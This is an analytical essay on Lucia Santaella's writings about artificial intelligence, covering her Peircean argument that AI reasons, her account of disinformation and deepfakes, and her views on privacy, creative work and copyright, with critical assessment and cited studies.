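# Lucia Santaella on the risks, ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence

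## Who is Lucia Santaella, and what assumptions guide their judgements of AI?

Lucia Santaella is a Brazilian semiotician, who studies how signs (words, images, sounds, data) produce meaning, and a full professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP). After decades of work on language and media, they turned to artificial intelligence and have since published several books and many articles about it, nearly all in Portuguese. Santaella insists that AI is intelligent and even reasons, and also wants governments to regulate it because of the damage it can do. These two views seldom go together. Santaella wrote many of the texts in response to a particular model or news story, so their dates matter.

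Santaella took a doctorate in literary theory at PUC-SP in 1973 and the *livre-docência*, a senior Brazilian academic qualification, at the University of São Paulo (USP) in 1993. They specialise in Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who founded the version of semiotics in which they work. The Charles S. Peirce Society elected them president in 2007, according to a biography from IHU (2022), an institute at the Brazilian university Unisinos. In *O que pode a inteligência artificial?*, Santaella told Ormaneze (2024) that choosing Peirce was lonely because Latin American universities preferred the French post-structuralists. Santaella also spent many years studying media, and PUC-SP's *Curriculum Síntese Inglês* lists research on technical images (1989–1991), new sound technologies (1992–1995) and words and images in the media (2000–2003). Their 2003 book on the "posthuman",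 about what technology does to the body and to culture, led them to study connected objects and then AI. In 2021 Santaella became the first holder of USP's Oscar Sala Chair, as Prado (2022) reported, and devoted the year to the "symbiosis" of humans and technology, with AI at its centre. By 2024 they had published 57 books and almost 500 articles.

The main books on AI and its surroundings are these:

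- *A pós-verdade é verdadeira ou falsa?* (2018, "Is post-truth true or false?"), on the condition in which emotion and belief shape public opinion more than facts do.
- *Humanos hiper-híbridos* (2021, "Hyper-hybrid humans"), on language and culture in the second age of the internet.
- *Neo-humano* (2022), a history of human cognition from speech to AI.
- *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* (March 2023, "Is artificial intelligence intelligent?"), with chapters on Peirce, consciousness, and human and machine learning.
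- *Há como deter a invasão do ChatGPT?* (2023, "Is there a way to stop the ChatGPT invasion?").

### Technology as a prosthesis

Santaella uses the word "prosthesis" for any technology that extends a human capacity, from the alphabet to AI, and holds that every prosthesis brings both gains and losses. Their standard example is writing. Plato's dialogues contain complaints that the alphabet would ruin memory, and Santaella (2025), in *A inteligência artificial sob a égide da ética*, accepts the complaint. People who can store knowledge externally have less need to remember it, so their own memories weaken. But the community gains a memory that no single member could have kept, which is why people today can still read the Greek philosophers.

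The example shows that a loss can be real and still be worth bearing, but it is a weaker guide to a new case. The people whose memories faded were not the people who later enjoyed the library, and the favourable judgement relies on more than two thousand years of hindsight. The example does not show that the gains will exceed the losses next time, and Santaella does not say that they will. In *Inteligência contínua*, Santaella (2023) wrote that the growth of human cognition is in no way the same as progress, a word they regard as an invention that feeds capitalist ideals. The journal accepted the article on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

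On Santaella's account, intelligence grows outside the skull. Cave paintings and early scripts moved memory out of the body, printing sped up the process, cameras and phonographs extended the senses, and computers took over functions of the brain. Signs connect the mind to machines because they can exist equally well in both. Santaella thinks the British philosopher Andy Clark missed this connection in the theory of the "extended mind", which passes from the brain to its tools with nothing to link them. Santaella calls the result of this growth the "neo-human", a human being whose cognition has spread so far into machines that older definitions of the human need revision.

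Santaella thinks the same idea explains why people resist AI so strongly. Speech and gesture are techniques too, but they feel natural because they stay inside the body, while techniques that leave the body feel foreign. Santaella told Ormaneze that the camera was the first prosthesis to become a partner in making images, and that each later one has revived people's feeling that something is robbing them of a privilege they thought was theirs alone. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video for the public, strengthens that feeling because it has entered language.

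Although every prosthesis has two sides, Santaella writes more about AI's harms than its benefits because, according to the 2025 article, the benefits "speak for themselves and obviously do not need defenders", while the harms must be fought. This is a sensible choice for a critic, given how much the companies that sell AI already spend on praising it. But nobody can decide whether a harm is tolerable without some estimate of the benefits, and the article offers none.

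### Why Santaella says that AI thinks and reasons

Santaella defends AI's intelligence at length, even if they leave its benefits undefended. *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* argues that predictive AI, which finds patterns in past data to forecast or classify, is intelligent because it learns. Santaella (2023) explains how it learns in *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana*. In backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, an algorithm compares the network's output with the output its builders wanted and adjusts the connections, layer by layer, to bring the two closer. Santaella argues that, because learning is central to human intelligence, it is a mistake to deny intelligence to a system that learns, corrects its errors and reaches its targets.

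Santaella treats consciousness as separate from intelligence. Consciousness is private experience that nobody can share, whereas intelligence passes between people through languages and codes. They also concede large differences between human and artificial intelligence. Human intelligence belongs to a body with hormones and fatigue, and humans can imagine and anticipate, while AI as of 2023 responded only to the data it had.

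A year later the claim grew. OpenAI had just released o1, a model designed to spend more time working through a problem before answering, and its developers said that it reasoned like a human. Santaella (2024), in *Novos dilemas da IA*, set out to show that AI does think and reason, though without mistaking this for human intelligence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Thinking is a kind of action, and it exists only in signs. Structural linguistics had tied thought to language, and semiotics extended the point to images, sounds and every other kind of sign. To think is to have signs in action.
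2. Reasoning is that action under self-control. Without control, thought wanders among memories and distractions, or follows associations between things that resemble or adjoin each other.
3. Logic is separate from psychology. A person's thinking is an inner dialogue, in which the present self puts its case to the self of the next moment, and feeling, desire and will colour all of it. Logic leaves the colouring out and describes the skeleton of the inference, which is more or less the same for all minds.
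4. Logical reasoning has three types: abduction, induction and deduction. Santaella puts abduction aside as something AI could not yet do.
5. Induction extends what is true of a sample to the whole class. Peirce distinguished several varieties, and AI uses the statistical one, which takes the value found in a sample as approximately the value for the class.
6. Deduction, correctly done, never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Peirce included deductions about probabilities, and Santaella finds these in the mathematics of neural networks.
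7. Neural networks classify, select, correlate and model data. These are basic operations of reasoning, so neural networks reason.

Santaella's argument relies most on the separation of logic from psychology, which is sound as far as it goes. If logic describes inference without the feelings that accompany it, then a machine's lack of feeling does not prove that it cannot infer. The last step is much weaker, because a statistical method may rest on inductive logic without the device that runs it doing any reasoning. A pocket calculator gets its sums right, but few people credit it with thought. Santaella responds to this doubt by asking, of networks that adjust their weights, "If this is not reasoning, then what could be?" The technical evidence comes from a newspaper explainer and an online textbook, and Santaella acknowledges that the mathematics is beyond their knowledge.

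In this scheme, self-control is the one condition that separates reasoning from mere thinking, but Santaella never checks in the essay whether a neural network meets it. Training involves control, because errors are used to adjust the weights. But people choose the target and write the algorithm that makes the adjustments, as Santaella points out when discussing human responsibility for AI. After training, a simple feedforward network passes each input through fixed weights to an output and does not go back over the result. A language model that continues a sentence from patterns of which words usually occur together seems, if anything, closer to the associative thinking that Santaella contrasts with reasoning.

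Models like o1 are better evidence for Santaella's case. Such a model writes out intermediate steps and can replace a faulty one before it answers, so the signs it has already produced govern those that follow, which is recognisably action under control. Oddly, Santaella instead takes the evidence from a catalogue of ten network architectures, some dating from the 1980s. If all of those reason, a spam filter does too, and OpenAI announced nothing new. Santaella seems ready to accept this, since they write that AI reasons in any of its forms and that plants also perform logical operations.

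Whether the word fits depends on what "self-control" requires. If it means using feedback to steer a process towards a standard, the word fits o1 and its successors well and older networks loosely. If a reasoner must also be able to question and replace the standard, the essay has no evidence that any network of 2024 qualified.

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, argues that AI is agency and not intelligence. In *No debemos intentar frenar la IA*, an interview with Fontevecchia (2026), Floridi maintained that AI acts and produces effects while understanding nothing. Santaella had called this split between agency and intelligence mistaken in the 2025 article. They disagree partly over what the word "intelligence" means, since Santaella requires only learning while Floridi requires understanding. But they also disagree in substance, because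 setting consciousness aside does not settle whether a system grasps what its signs refer to. Santaella comes closest to an answer in the 2024 essay, which remarks that "context" can mean a system of internal references, like the one that makes syntax work, as well as the ground people walk on. This helps explain how a model produces well-formed sentences, but it does less to show that the model knows what they are about. Santaella ends the same essay by placing AI, which has no body, outside the world in which humans walk.

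### Abduction, the reasoning Santaella kept for humans

Abduction is Peirce's name for the reasoning that proposes a new hypothesis. A doctor who guesses at the cause of strange symptoms is using it. Deduction then works out what else should be true if the guess is right, and induction compares those predictions with the facts. Santaella told Ormaneze that abduction is an instinctive kind of reasoning and that science owes all its discoveries to it. In the essay on o1, Santaella described it as a hybrid of instinct and reason that is "for now" a human privilege.

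When an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians had left open, whether the result counts as abduction depends on the definition. The finished proof is deduction, but someone or something first had to find a route that nobody had found before. If abduction means coming up with a new idea that then stands up to testing, the search for a proof is full of it, though a stricter reader could reply that mathematicians had supplied the conjecture. If abduction has to spring from instinct, as Santaella's wording suggests, no theorem could settle the question, because the answer would depend on what kind of creature did the work. That last reading fits badly with the words "for now", which imply that a more capable machine could change the answer.

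### Neither apocalyptic nor integrated

In the 1960s the Italian semiotician Umberto Eco sorted critics of mass culture into two camps. The "apocalyptic" saw television, comics and popular song as the ruin of culture, and the "integrated" welcomed them without much thought. When Ormaneze asked in 2024 whether AI had revived the dispute, Santaella agreed that it had, and that the dispute was as fruitless as before. Santaella said that every new medium draws the same first reactions. Some people absorb it as if it had fallen from the sky, while others demonise it because it disturbs their mental habits. Both reactions had become extremely intense since late 2022, when generative AI became available to the public.

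Beyond preferring moderation, Santaella thinks that being for or against AI as a whole misdescribes the situation. Following the French thinker Bruno Latour, they hold that modern thought keeps producing mixtures and then hiding them behind pure opposites, such as nature and society or subject and object. They see "human intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" as another false opposition of this kind, because a person who writes with a machine that people trained on human language is already part of a mixture.

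Santaella applied this view when Ormaneze raised the case of the Jabuti, Brazil's main literary prize, whose organisers had disqualified a book cover made with generative AI. Santaella called prohibition foolish and wanted contests to write rules and prepare their judges. Santaella also said that raising problems about AI is inevitable and fear of it is natural, but that aversion is a form of alienation.

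That last judgement shows a weakness in using Eco's labels. Santaella attributes hostility to AI to wounded pride and the comfort of habit. This may well be true of many opponents, but explaining why people object does not answer their objections. The comparison with television also assumes that history is repeating itself, which Santaella doubts elsewhere in the interview. On jobs, they noted that optimists argue by analogy from earlier disruptions, and replied that the present one is closer to an earthquake under all previous certainties. If the past is too different to support the optimists, it also cannot show that today's alarm will fade as the alarm over television did.

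## How does Santaella explain disinformation, and what remedies do they propose?

Santaella follows the political philosopher Hannah Arendt in accepting that politicians lied long before the internet. They think the change around 2016 was in how fast false stories travel and in the closed circles where people receive them. Santaella told Barcelos (2022), in *Lucia Santaella*, that they began studying the subject in 2017. Two short books followed, *A pós-verdade é verdadeira ou falsa?* in 2018 and *De onde vem o poder da mentira?* ("Where does the power of lies come from?") in 2021. A long article in 2025 set out the full explanation and proposed remedies.

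### Is post-truth true?

The account below of the 2018 book relies on several academic reviews that quote it at length, not on the book itself. Santaella starts from the filter bubble, a term the internet activist Eli Pariser coined around 2010 for a feed that algorithms narrow until people mostly see views like their own. Conte, Habowski and Pugens (2022), in *Reseña de Santaella (2019) A pós-verdade é verdadeira ou falsa?*, quote Santaella's comparison of Google's personalised results to a one-way mirror, which reflects users' interests back at them while algorithms monitor what they click. But people also help build their own bubbles, because the mind recognises familiar patterns more easily than unfamiliar ones.

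Santaella concluded from a 2015 study by Nikolov and colleagues that people who get their news through social media run a greater risk of ending up in a bubble than people who use search engines. *Resenha* (Coradini, 2023) is inconsistent on this point, saying in the same sentence that search filters are more dangerous and that their users are less likely to fall into bubbles. The quotations in Conte and colleagues attribute the greater risk to social media. However, measuring how narrow people's sources are does not show how this affects their opinions.

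Santaella argues that bubbles help false news spread, though they do not cause it. Sensational headlines attract clicks, which lead to shares, and emotion overrides people's common sense. Post-truth is the wider condition in which emotion outweighs fact. Liars used to want people to believe their version of events, but in post-truth politics, according to Santaella, the truth is secondary and liars aim to strengthen prejudices that people already hold.

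According to São Thiago's *A veracidade no contexto contemporâneo*, Santaella considers post-truth real where the truth about events is concerned, because people do ignore and distort what happened, but questionable or false as an idea in science and philosophy. Habowski, Conte and Milbradt (2020), in *A pós-verdade é verdadeira ou falsa?*, give Santaella's reason: scientists work with truths that are always open to dispute, so a flat-earther can mislead the public without changing how science is done. This is a fair defence of scientific method, but it does little to help a health ministry when the public ignores its advice.

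Santaella considers art and literature the strongest barrier against post-truth because artists show possible truths and break up clichés, and "it is difficult to deceive regenerated sensibilities". The reviewers report no evidence for this. The claim is also close to circular, because a sensibility that can still be deceived presumably does not count as regenerated.

Ferro (2022), in *Só a arte nos salvará da mentira?*, admired the passage on art but criticised the practical advice more than the other reviewers did. Santaella proposed regulating social media companies and educating their users, and borrowed another author's tips to know your neighbours on the networks, keep a balanced media diet and browse other people's feeds. Ferro replied that none of this was new and that media education offered little hope in a country with such poor basic schooling. Ferro also wanted Brazilian examples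 of the fight over factual truth, and suggested the National Truth Commission, which President Dilma Rousseff set up in 2011 to document the abuses of the military dictatorship.

### Why lies last

According to reviewers, the 2021 book turns from the networks to the people who lie and the people who believe them. Barrelin (2023), in *Verdade e mentira*, reports that Santaella defines a lie by its intention, so people who say false things by mistake, or because they need to hold on to an illusion, are not lying.

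To explain why lies persist, Santaella turns to Peirce's essay on how people settle their beliefs. Peirce described four methods. People can repeat a belief to themselves until it sticks (tenacity), accept what an authority tells them, adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason (the a priori method, which Santaella thinks expresses instinct), or revise their beliefs to fit external facts, as scientists do. This explains how a lie can survive after the correction has reached the person who believes it, which the bubble account does not. But people also hold most of their true beliefs on authority, including nearly everything they know about astronomy, so which authorities they trust matters at least as much as which method they use.

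Santaella ends the book by presenting ignorance as the condition that allows disinformation to grow. São José and Munaro (2023), in *De onde vem o poder da mentira?*, connect this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when disinformation killed people, and to Santaella's call for public policies that would bring the subject into school curricula and teacher training.

### How information becomes disinformation

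Santaella, in *Razões e consequências do dilúvio de desinformação*, the 2025 article, describes the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm fills a person's feed, which saves them the trouble of visiting each page or friend and keeps them among the things they already like.
2. The person therefore meets mainly people who think, feel and act as they do, and this agreement confirms what they believed.
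3. Groups that seldom hear one another become enraged opponents, in what Santaella calls a culture of hatred.
4. False stories enter this setting looking like everything else. A feed gives a newspaper report and a stranger's invention the same format, so users in a hurry take both for news.
5. Bots, programs that post automatically, deliver a story within 2 to 10 seconds. The more people meet it, the more believe it and pass it on.

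Santaella also claims that information turns into its opposite when there is far too much of it. This makes sense only together with the fourth step, because quantity alone does not make information false. Readers once had cues for judging a message, such as the name of the newspaper that printed it, and a feed weakens those cues while multiplying the messages.

Santaella distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A lie is a deliberate falsehood. Fake news is broader, covering any message made to deceive and presented as news, even if it contains no outright lie. Disinformation is the effect on a person who receives the message and comes to believe in events that never took place. Elsewhere in the article, they quote the UNESCO handbook on journalism, which defines disinformation as a deliberate attempt to confuse or manipulate. The two definitions conflict when, for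 example, an aunt sincerely forwards a false cure to her relatives. Under Santaella's definition, she has spread disinformation if her relatives believe it, while UNESCO would call it incorrect information because she meant no harm. Santaella does not reconcile the definitions, but legislators who wanted to punish disinformation would have to choose between them.

The word "bot" causes a similar difficulty because Santaella applies it to the program that orders a Facebook feed, to customer-service chatbots and to automated accounts that spread lies. Automated accounts add posts, while a feed algorithm selects among posts that others have written, so removing every fake account would leave the bubbles intact. In an earlier article, *As irmãs siamesas fake news e pós-verdade expandidas nas deepfakes*, Santaella (2021) also cited findings that a false story took about 10 hours to reach 1,500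 Twitter users and a true one about 60, and that humans contributed more to the spread than bots did.

### From the "anticlimax" to Brazil's elections

Santaella calls 2016 the "anticlimax" of social networks. The web had arrived in the mid-1990s with the promise that anyone could take part in public conversation, and Orkut, Facebook and Twitter seemed to fulfil it. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, observers looked to false news for an explanation. As early as September 2017, Santaella told Tolentino Souza (2018), in *Pós-digital*, that "big data" had elected Trump.

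Santaella's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that counted Trump's campaign among its clients. Santaella says that the researcher Aleksandr Kogan built a personality test, which Facebook allowed for academic purposes, and then sold the data of 50 million users to the firm. Santaella was still using that figure, which comes from early news reports, in 2025, although Facebook had raised its own estimate to as many as 87 million people in April 2018. Most of them had never taken the test, because the app also collected data about the friends of those who had.

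Santaella writes that investigative journalists uncovered Cambridge Analytica's influence on the presidential election, but the journalists uncovered only the harvesting and sale of the data. Nobody has shown how many votes it changed. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the firm had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. The scandal is good evidence that privacy was breached, but not that targeted messages decide elections.

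Disinformation shocked Brazil in the 2018 presidential election. Santaella gives the example of the "gay kit", a false story about material for schools. They add that politicians had learned from Trump to discredit the press by calling it fake news. The reporter Patrícia Campos Mello revealed that people were paying for mass messages full of falsehoods in favour of Jair Bolsonaro, and then became the target of a defamation campaign. Santaella observes that a question about signs had become a legal matter by the 2022 election, when the Supreme Court was investigating people close to Bolsonaro's government over a network that spread attacks and threats against the court's judges.

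These events don't fit the first steps of the mechanism well. Much of the mass messaging of 2018 went through WhatsApp, where messages appear in the order they arrive and no algorithm selects them to suit the reader's taste. Money, organisation and trust among relatives and friends explain that campaign better than a filter bubble.

### Do bubbles cause the hostility?

Santaella deserves credit for citing evidence against their own account. They report that Schulz (2021) drew on several studies to show that fake news makes up a tiny share of what Americans read and watch. Polarisation may owe more to conventional news, or to people avoiding the news, than to fabricated stories. Other research suggested that people fall for falsehoods more because of "lazy thinking" than because of partisanship. Santaella calls these findings significant and disquieting but does not revise their account in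 response. A small share could still do harm if a few voters consumed most of it, or if one rumour dominated public debate for a week, but Santaella does not make that argument.

Experiments on feeds test the mechanism more directly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on more than 23,000 people during the 2020 US election. Cutting the posts that some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on their hostility to the other party or their belief in false claims. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that targeted hostile posts rather than like-minded ones. For ten days of the 2024 campaign, the researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X so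 that some saw more posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and others saw fewer. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder among users who saw more of these posts and warmer among those who saw fewer.

Santaella's explanation is therefore stronger on the culture of hatred than on the bubble. People can read a lot from their own side without coming to hate the other, but regular exposure to contempt does seem to make them more hostile. That effect was small, and both experiments were short and took place in the United States, so they cannot rule out a slower effect over years or a different one in Brazil.

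### Four remedies

Santaella has some hope for professional journalism. During the Brazilian protests of June 2013, the traditional press misread the public mood, and people followed events on social networks instead. Santaella believes this has now reversed, with journalism becoming a refuge for those who value factual truth as falsehoods multiply on the networks. They give no figures on readership or trust. Journalism also seems least likely to attract the people who need it, since Souza and Santaella (2021) noted in *Deepfakes na perspectiva da semiótica* that many people turned to social networks partly because they expected less manipulation there than from the traditional media.

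Santaella calls fact-checkers such as Lupa and Aos Fatos, both founded in 2015, a dam against disinformation. They check published claims against sources, using bots of their own. Their work is valuable, as Santaella says, but a check usually appears after the story has spread. If post-truth means that people no longer much care whether a story is true, proof that it is false will not change their minds.

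Education is the remedy Santaella trusts most. They want teaching "for and in the networks", so that people understand how feeds work, and a broader education that Santaella (2018) described in a July essay as one in sensitivity, care for others and curiosity. The 2025 article cites 2019 figures in support. That year, 81 million Brazilians had not finished secondary school, including 13 to 14 million who could not read and about 49 million who were functionally illiterate. These figures show an educational disaster, but they do not show that people with less schooling believe more falsehoods. Santaella's own account of disinformation begins in the United States and Britain, which have much better schools, and "lazy thinking" is not limited to people with little schooling. They concede that the reform will take a long time, so Ferro's objection still applies to the elections held before it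 takes effect.

Santaella has come to put more emphasis on law. In the 2017 interview they told Tolentino Souza that filtering what people post is akin to censorship, and that bubbles are fragile because "reality speaks loudly". By 2021 they held that false news could not be stopped without strict laws for the platforms, and a year later they told Barcelos that it was naive to wait for the companies to act. Their worry about censorship remained, however. In TECCOGS's *Deepfake* (2021), a journal issue that Santaella edited, they interviewed Demi Getschko, who heads the body that coordinates Brazil's internet domains. Getschko feared that hasty laws would give the platforms even more control, and preferred to hold people who write falsehoods responsible and teach readers to be sceptical. Santaella called these views wise, but in 2025 still asked for rigorous regulation without saying what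 a platform would have to do or who would decide what is false. The experiment on X suggests one way to avoid having to decide what is false, because its designers lowered people's hostility by changing the order of posts, without anyone having to judge whether the posts were true.

### Deepfakes and generative AI

A deepfake is a video or recording in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they never did. Writing in 2021, Santaella considered deepfakes worse than written falsehoods. Drawing on Peirce's theory of perception, they argued that people cannot doubt what they see while they are seeing it, and doubt it afterwards only if something prompts a second look. Santaella gave Barcelos further reasons why viewers may never take that second look: audiences used to dubbed films overlook lips that do not match the words, phone screens hide small flaws, and the tools keep getting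 better and easier to obtain. A rough, home-made look does not protect viewers either, since they tend to take it as a sign of honesty.

The theory supports a more modest conclusion than Santaella draws. If doubt is possible at the second look, a warning or a reliable source can still correct the first impression, and journalists can check whether a politician gave a speech just as they check a written claim. During the 2022 campaign, a doctored clip of *Jornal Nacional*, Brazil's best-known news programme, showed its presenter announcing a poll with the candidates' positions reversed, and anyone could compare the clip with the published poll.

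Generative AI has since made such clips cheap to make. In 2025 Santaella wrote that it had made fake news and deepfakes more intense and more dangerous, but gave the subject one paragraph and left the rest for another occasion. According to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026), the fact-checking organisation Observatório Lupa found that such content increased by 308% in a year, or roughly fourfold if the percentage is right. Ferreira (2026), in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*, reported on another Lupa study, of 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages, and on fact-checkers' advice to be more vigilant than ever. Such counts depend partly on what fact-checkers choose to examine, but a 308% increase is unlikely to come from selection alone.

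In 2021, Santaella advised running educational campaigns until people learned to treat deepfakes with suspicion. Since a good deepfake looks like a real recording, people who follow this advice will have to suspect real recordings too, and a politician filmed admitting to a bribe can call the video a fake. That would undermine factual truth, which Santaella most wants to protect. In their semiotics, factual truth depends on signs physically connected to the event, and for more than a century photographs and film were the most familiar of these.

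## What harms does Santaella see for privacy, work and education?

In the 2025 article on AI ethics, Santaella treats generative AI's ease of use as its biggest difference from predictive AI. Making a deepfake once took some skill, but now almost anyone with a phone can do it. Predictive AI passes from developers to companies and institutions, whereas generative AI "fell straight into the lap of users". Santaella argues that the two kinds raise different ethical problems, which general talk about "AI ethics" hides.

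### Predictive and generative AI

Santaella describes the stages of building and using a predictive system. Developers train a statistical model on historical data, check its accuracy and test it under different conditions. A client then uses the model in its daily business to produce forecasts and alerts. She points out that a fault at any stage contaminates the result. If a bank's old records show that it lent less to people from poor districts, a model trained on them will probably recommend the same pattern of lending, and applicants may never learn that the bank uses a model.

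Santaella places the ethical problems of generative AI at a "more micro" level because the user types a request and decides what to do with the answer. She lists false and offensive content, copyright breaches, leaks of confidential data, prejudices copied from the training material, and lost jobs. The problem she considers most typical of generative AI is that nobody can reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A student or a journalist can therefore choose to treat ChatGPT as a partner or use it to deceive others.

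But most of these harms do not begin with the user. Developers choose the training data, which causes much of the prejudice and copyright trouble, and employers decide whom to dismiss. Santaella opens the article with a warning from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who doubts that an ethics built around individuals with free will can deal with systems that spread decisions across people and machines. Yet Santaella ends by turning to that kind of ethics, asking each user to make ethics a matter of their own conscience.

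Santaella reports that most publications on predictive AI rely on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, social impact, accountability, privacy and security, and transparency. She calls them "great and valuable words" and wants to keep them as warning signs, but complains that they are full of ambiguities in practice. Fairness in hiring, for example, could mean accepting the same share of male and female applicants, or the same share of qualified men and qualified women. These policies produce different results if the proportion of qualified applicants differs between the groups.

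Suppose the employer now asks a chatbot to read the applications and rank them. The technology is generative, but ranking people is the sort of task Santaella assigns to predictive AI, and the user is an institution. TECCOGS's *Manual Ético para o uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (2023), an ethics manual for universities that Santaella edited, allows for combining the two types of AI. Its examples are a company that designs a product with generative AI and forecasts demand with predictive AI, and a generative system that makes up realistic data for training a predictive one. In both, each system keeps its own task. The hiring chatbot does not fit this pattern, and the applicant, who bears the consequences, doesn't write the prompt or make any of the choices. All six principles apply to the employer, and an appeal to the user's conscience is addressed only to the recruiter.

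The distinction between predictive and generative AI conflates what a system produces with who uses it on whom. The two matched well enough when ChatGPT was new and mostly a personal tool, but they no longer match when a company uses a language model to make decisions about people. In the talk *Inteligência artificial*, Santaella (2025) proposed a division that handles such cases better. She argued for studying "situated" AI, field by field, because AI does not behave the same way in education, health, law and banking. Under this division, a chatbot's ranking of job applicants is an employment matter whatever the technology behind it, and the employer has to meet the standards of fair hiring. Santaella also repeated the predictive-generative distinction in the talk and did not say which division should come first.

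### Privacy as a counterweight to power

Santaella examines privacy more closely than any other principle in 2025, having written about its ambiguities since 2007. In *Travessias da digitalização*, an article on the history of the internet, Santaella (2024) described how early enthusiasm for social networks hid the growth of sensors, cameras and data centres beneath them. After Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013, disenchantment became as widespread as the surveillance. Santaella takes the word "datafication" from the Brazilian scholar André Lemos, who uses it to mean the translation of life into data that computers can track, measure and analyse.

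For Santaella, the most intimate loss of privacy is psychological. Santaella follows Fernanda Bruno, Anna Bentes and Paulo Faltay, who describe a "psychic economy of algorithms" in which platforms collect people's clicks, and the emotional tone of their clicks and posts, to predict and steer behaviour. Santaella concludes that algorithms infer people's desires and detect their passions and weaknesses. The article cites no measurements of how often these inferences are right, so it gives better evidence of what the companies are trying to do than of what they can do. A wrong inference can still do harm if an insurer or employer acts on it.

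Critics have given this economic power many names. The best known is "surveillance capitalism", the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy in which companies gather data about people's behaviour to predict and influence it. Santaella lists it with "platform capitalism", the "superindustry of the imaginary" and several other terms, and thinks they all essentially refer to the concentration of economic and political power in companies such as Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Google.

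In the 2025 article, Santaella remarks that women have written the most noticed books in the fight for privacy, and goes through several of them:

- April Falcon Doss, an American lawyer, asks who owns people's data, why they should care and what they can do. Because technology changes faster than the law, Doss wants individuals to learn to defend themselves and so put pressure on legislators.
- Carissa Véliz, a philosopher, goes further than Zuboff, in Santaella's view, by calling the technology companies vultures whose televisions, computers and phones spy on everything their owners do.
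- Wendy Chun, a media scholar whom Santaella discusses through a review by Alexander Galloway, attacks the belief that a correlation in data is neutral knowledge. A system that sorts people has to discriminate between them, and social prejudice can enter with the categories.

Santaella accepts the accusations but complains of the "repetitive discourse" of many authors who change only the tone of the words, and prefers the Brazilian scholar Eugênio Bucci, who argues that capital captures people's desire through what they look at. Santaella does not discuss what this implies for Doss's plan to arm users with information. If companies hold people through desire, users who know all about the tracking may keep scrolling, and the plan will disappoint. Galloway, whom Santaella quotes shortly afterwards, describes power as stifling desire more than inciting it. Santaella does not compare this with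 Bucci's view, which is nearly the opposite.

Santaella is harder on the American law professor Neil Richards, who bases the case for privacy on identity, freedom, protection and trust. She finds these concepts slippery and warns that they can lead to a "naive defence of Enlightenment notions" that later philosophers have criticised thoroughly. Her objection seems to be that Richards relies on a free and self-contained individual who does not exist. But Santaella wants to protect people from manipulation, and it is hard to say what is wrong with manipulation without some idea of a person who ought to make up their own mind.

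Santaella takes from Richards the idea that privacy is a "form of counterpower" that can help make societies built on data fairer. Privacy in this sense is more a limit on what companies can do to everybody than a person's wish to be left alone, which is why Santaella connects it with democracy. The Cambridge Analytica case shows why treating privacy as an individual matter is too weak, since being careful with their own clicks would not have protected the friends of people who took the test. The idea of counterpower also clears up part of the ambiguity, because a company whose customers have all clicked "I agree" may have respected their personal control over data without giving up any of its power. Santaella does not say who should exercise the counterpower or what data the law should forbid companies to collect, so the idea is mainly useful for judging other people's proposals.

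### Commissioned work and the artist's stubbornness

When Ormaneze asked in 2024 whether classic careers were breaking down, Santaella distinguished artists, who work "at risk and in the open", from designers, advertisers and others in the creative industries, who work to order. Santaella expected job losses to be most acute in commissioned work and in other professions that deal with language. Santaella thought that predictive AI was already changing work profoundly but that generative AI would go deeper because it had entered language, and inferred from this that no human practice would remain untouched.

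This is a good reason to expect generative AI to affect many occupations, but an occupation can change a great deal without shrinking. In 2025 Santaella added the usual economic argument that fewer people can now do the same amount of work. That argument holds only if the amount of work stays the same. Cheaper illustrations might lead publishers to order more of them, and the effect on illustrators would then depend on how many of the new orders go to people.

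Evidence from freelancers supports Santaella's more specific claim. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job posts on a large online freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% compared with posts for work that relied more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by 17%. These freelancers work to commission, so the losses came where Santaella expected them. However, the study counted job posts on one platform, not employment in the whole economy. The writing and coding jobs that remained were also more complex and better paid.

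Santaella is much more hopeful about artists. In the 2025 talk, Santaella cited a *Wired* report that people had generated 15 billion images with AI in about a year, a number that photography took 150 years to reach. Santaella said that AI does not create alone, since its images depend on the user's command. The danger is that the images become stereotyped, because a system trained on an enormous number of pictures tends towards the average, as television did at the height of mass communication. Artists can avoid this only by knowing unusual styles and refusing the first result, and Santaella said that whatever the system produces ready-made is worth little to them. Santaella's example is the Brazilian artist Giselle Beiguelman, who had to struggle against the system's age bias when making portraits of forgotten women from the past.

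That argument is persuasive in Beiguelman's case, because she could reject as many images as she needed to. But many clients who commission designers are content with average work, particularly when it arrives in seconds and costs almost nothing. Santaella ended the talk by saying that artists and visual producers would decide the future of AI images. For commissioned work, though, the people who pay will decide, as Santaella's own distinction between artists and the industry suggests.

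### Copyright and the Jabuti prize

Some illustrators object that image generators produce work resembling theirs. Santaella replied in the 2024 interview that similar results are not copies and that copyright applies to copies, "not to resemblances", but added that each case needed separate treatment. Santaella is right that nobody can own a style, but an image can infringe copyright without being an exact copy if it takes a substantial part of a protected work. The 2025 article comes closer to this, saying that AI risks infringement because its output is similar to what people have made.

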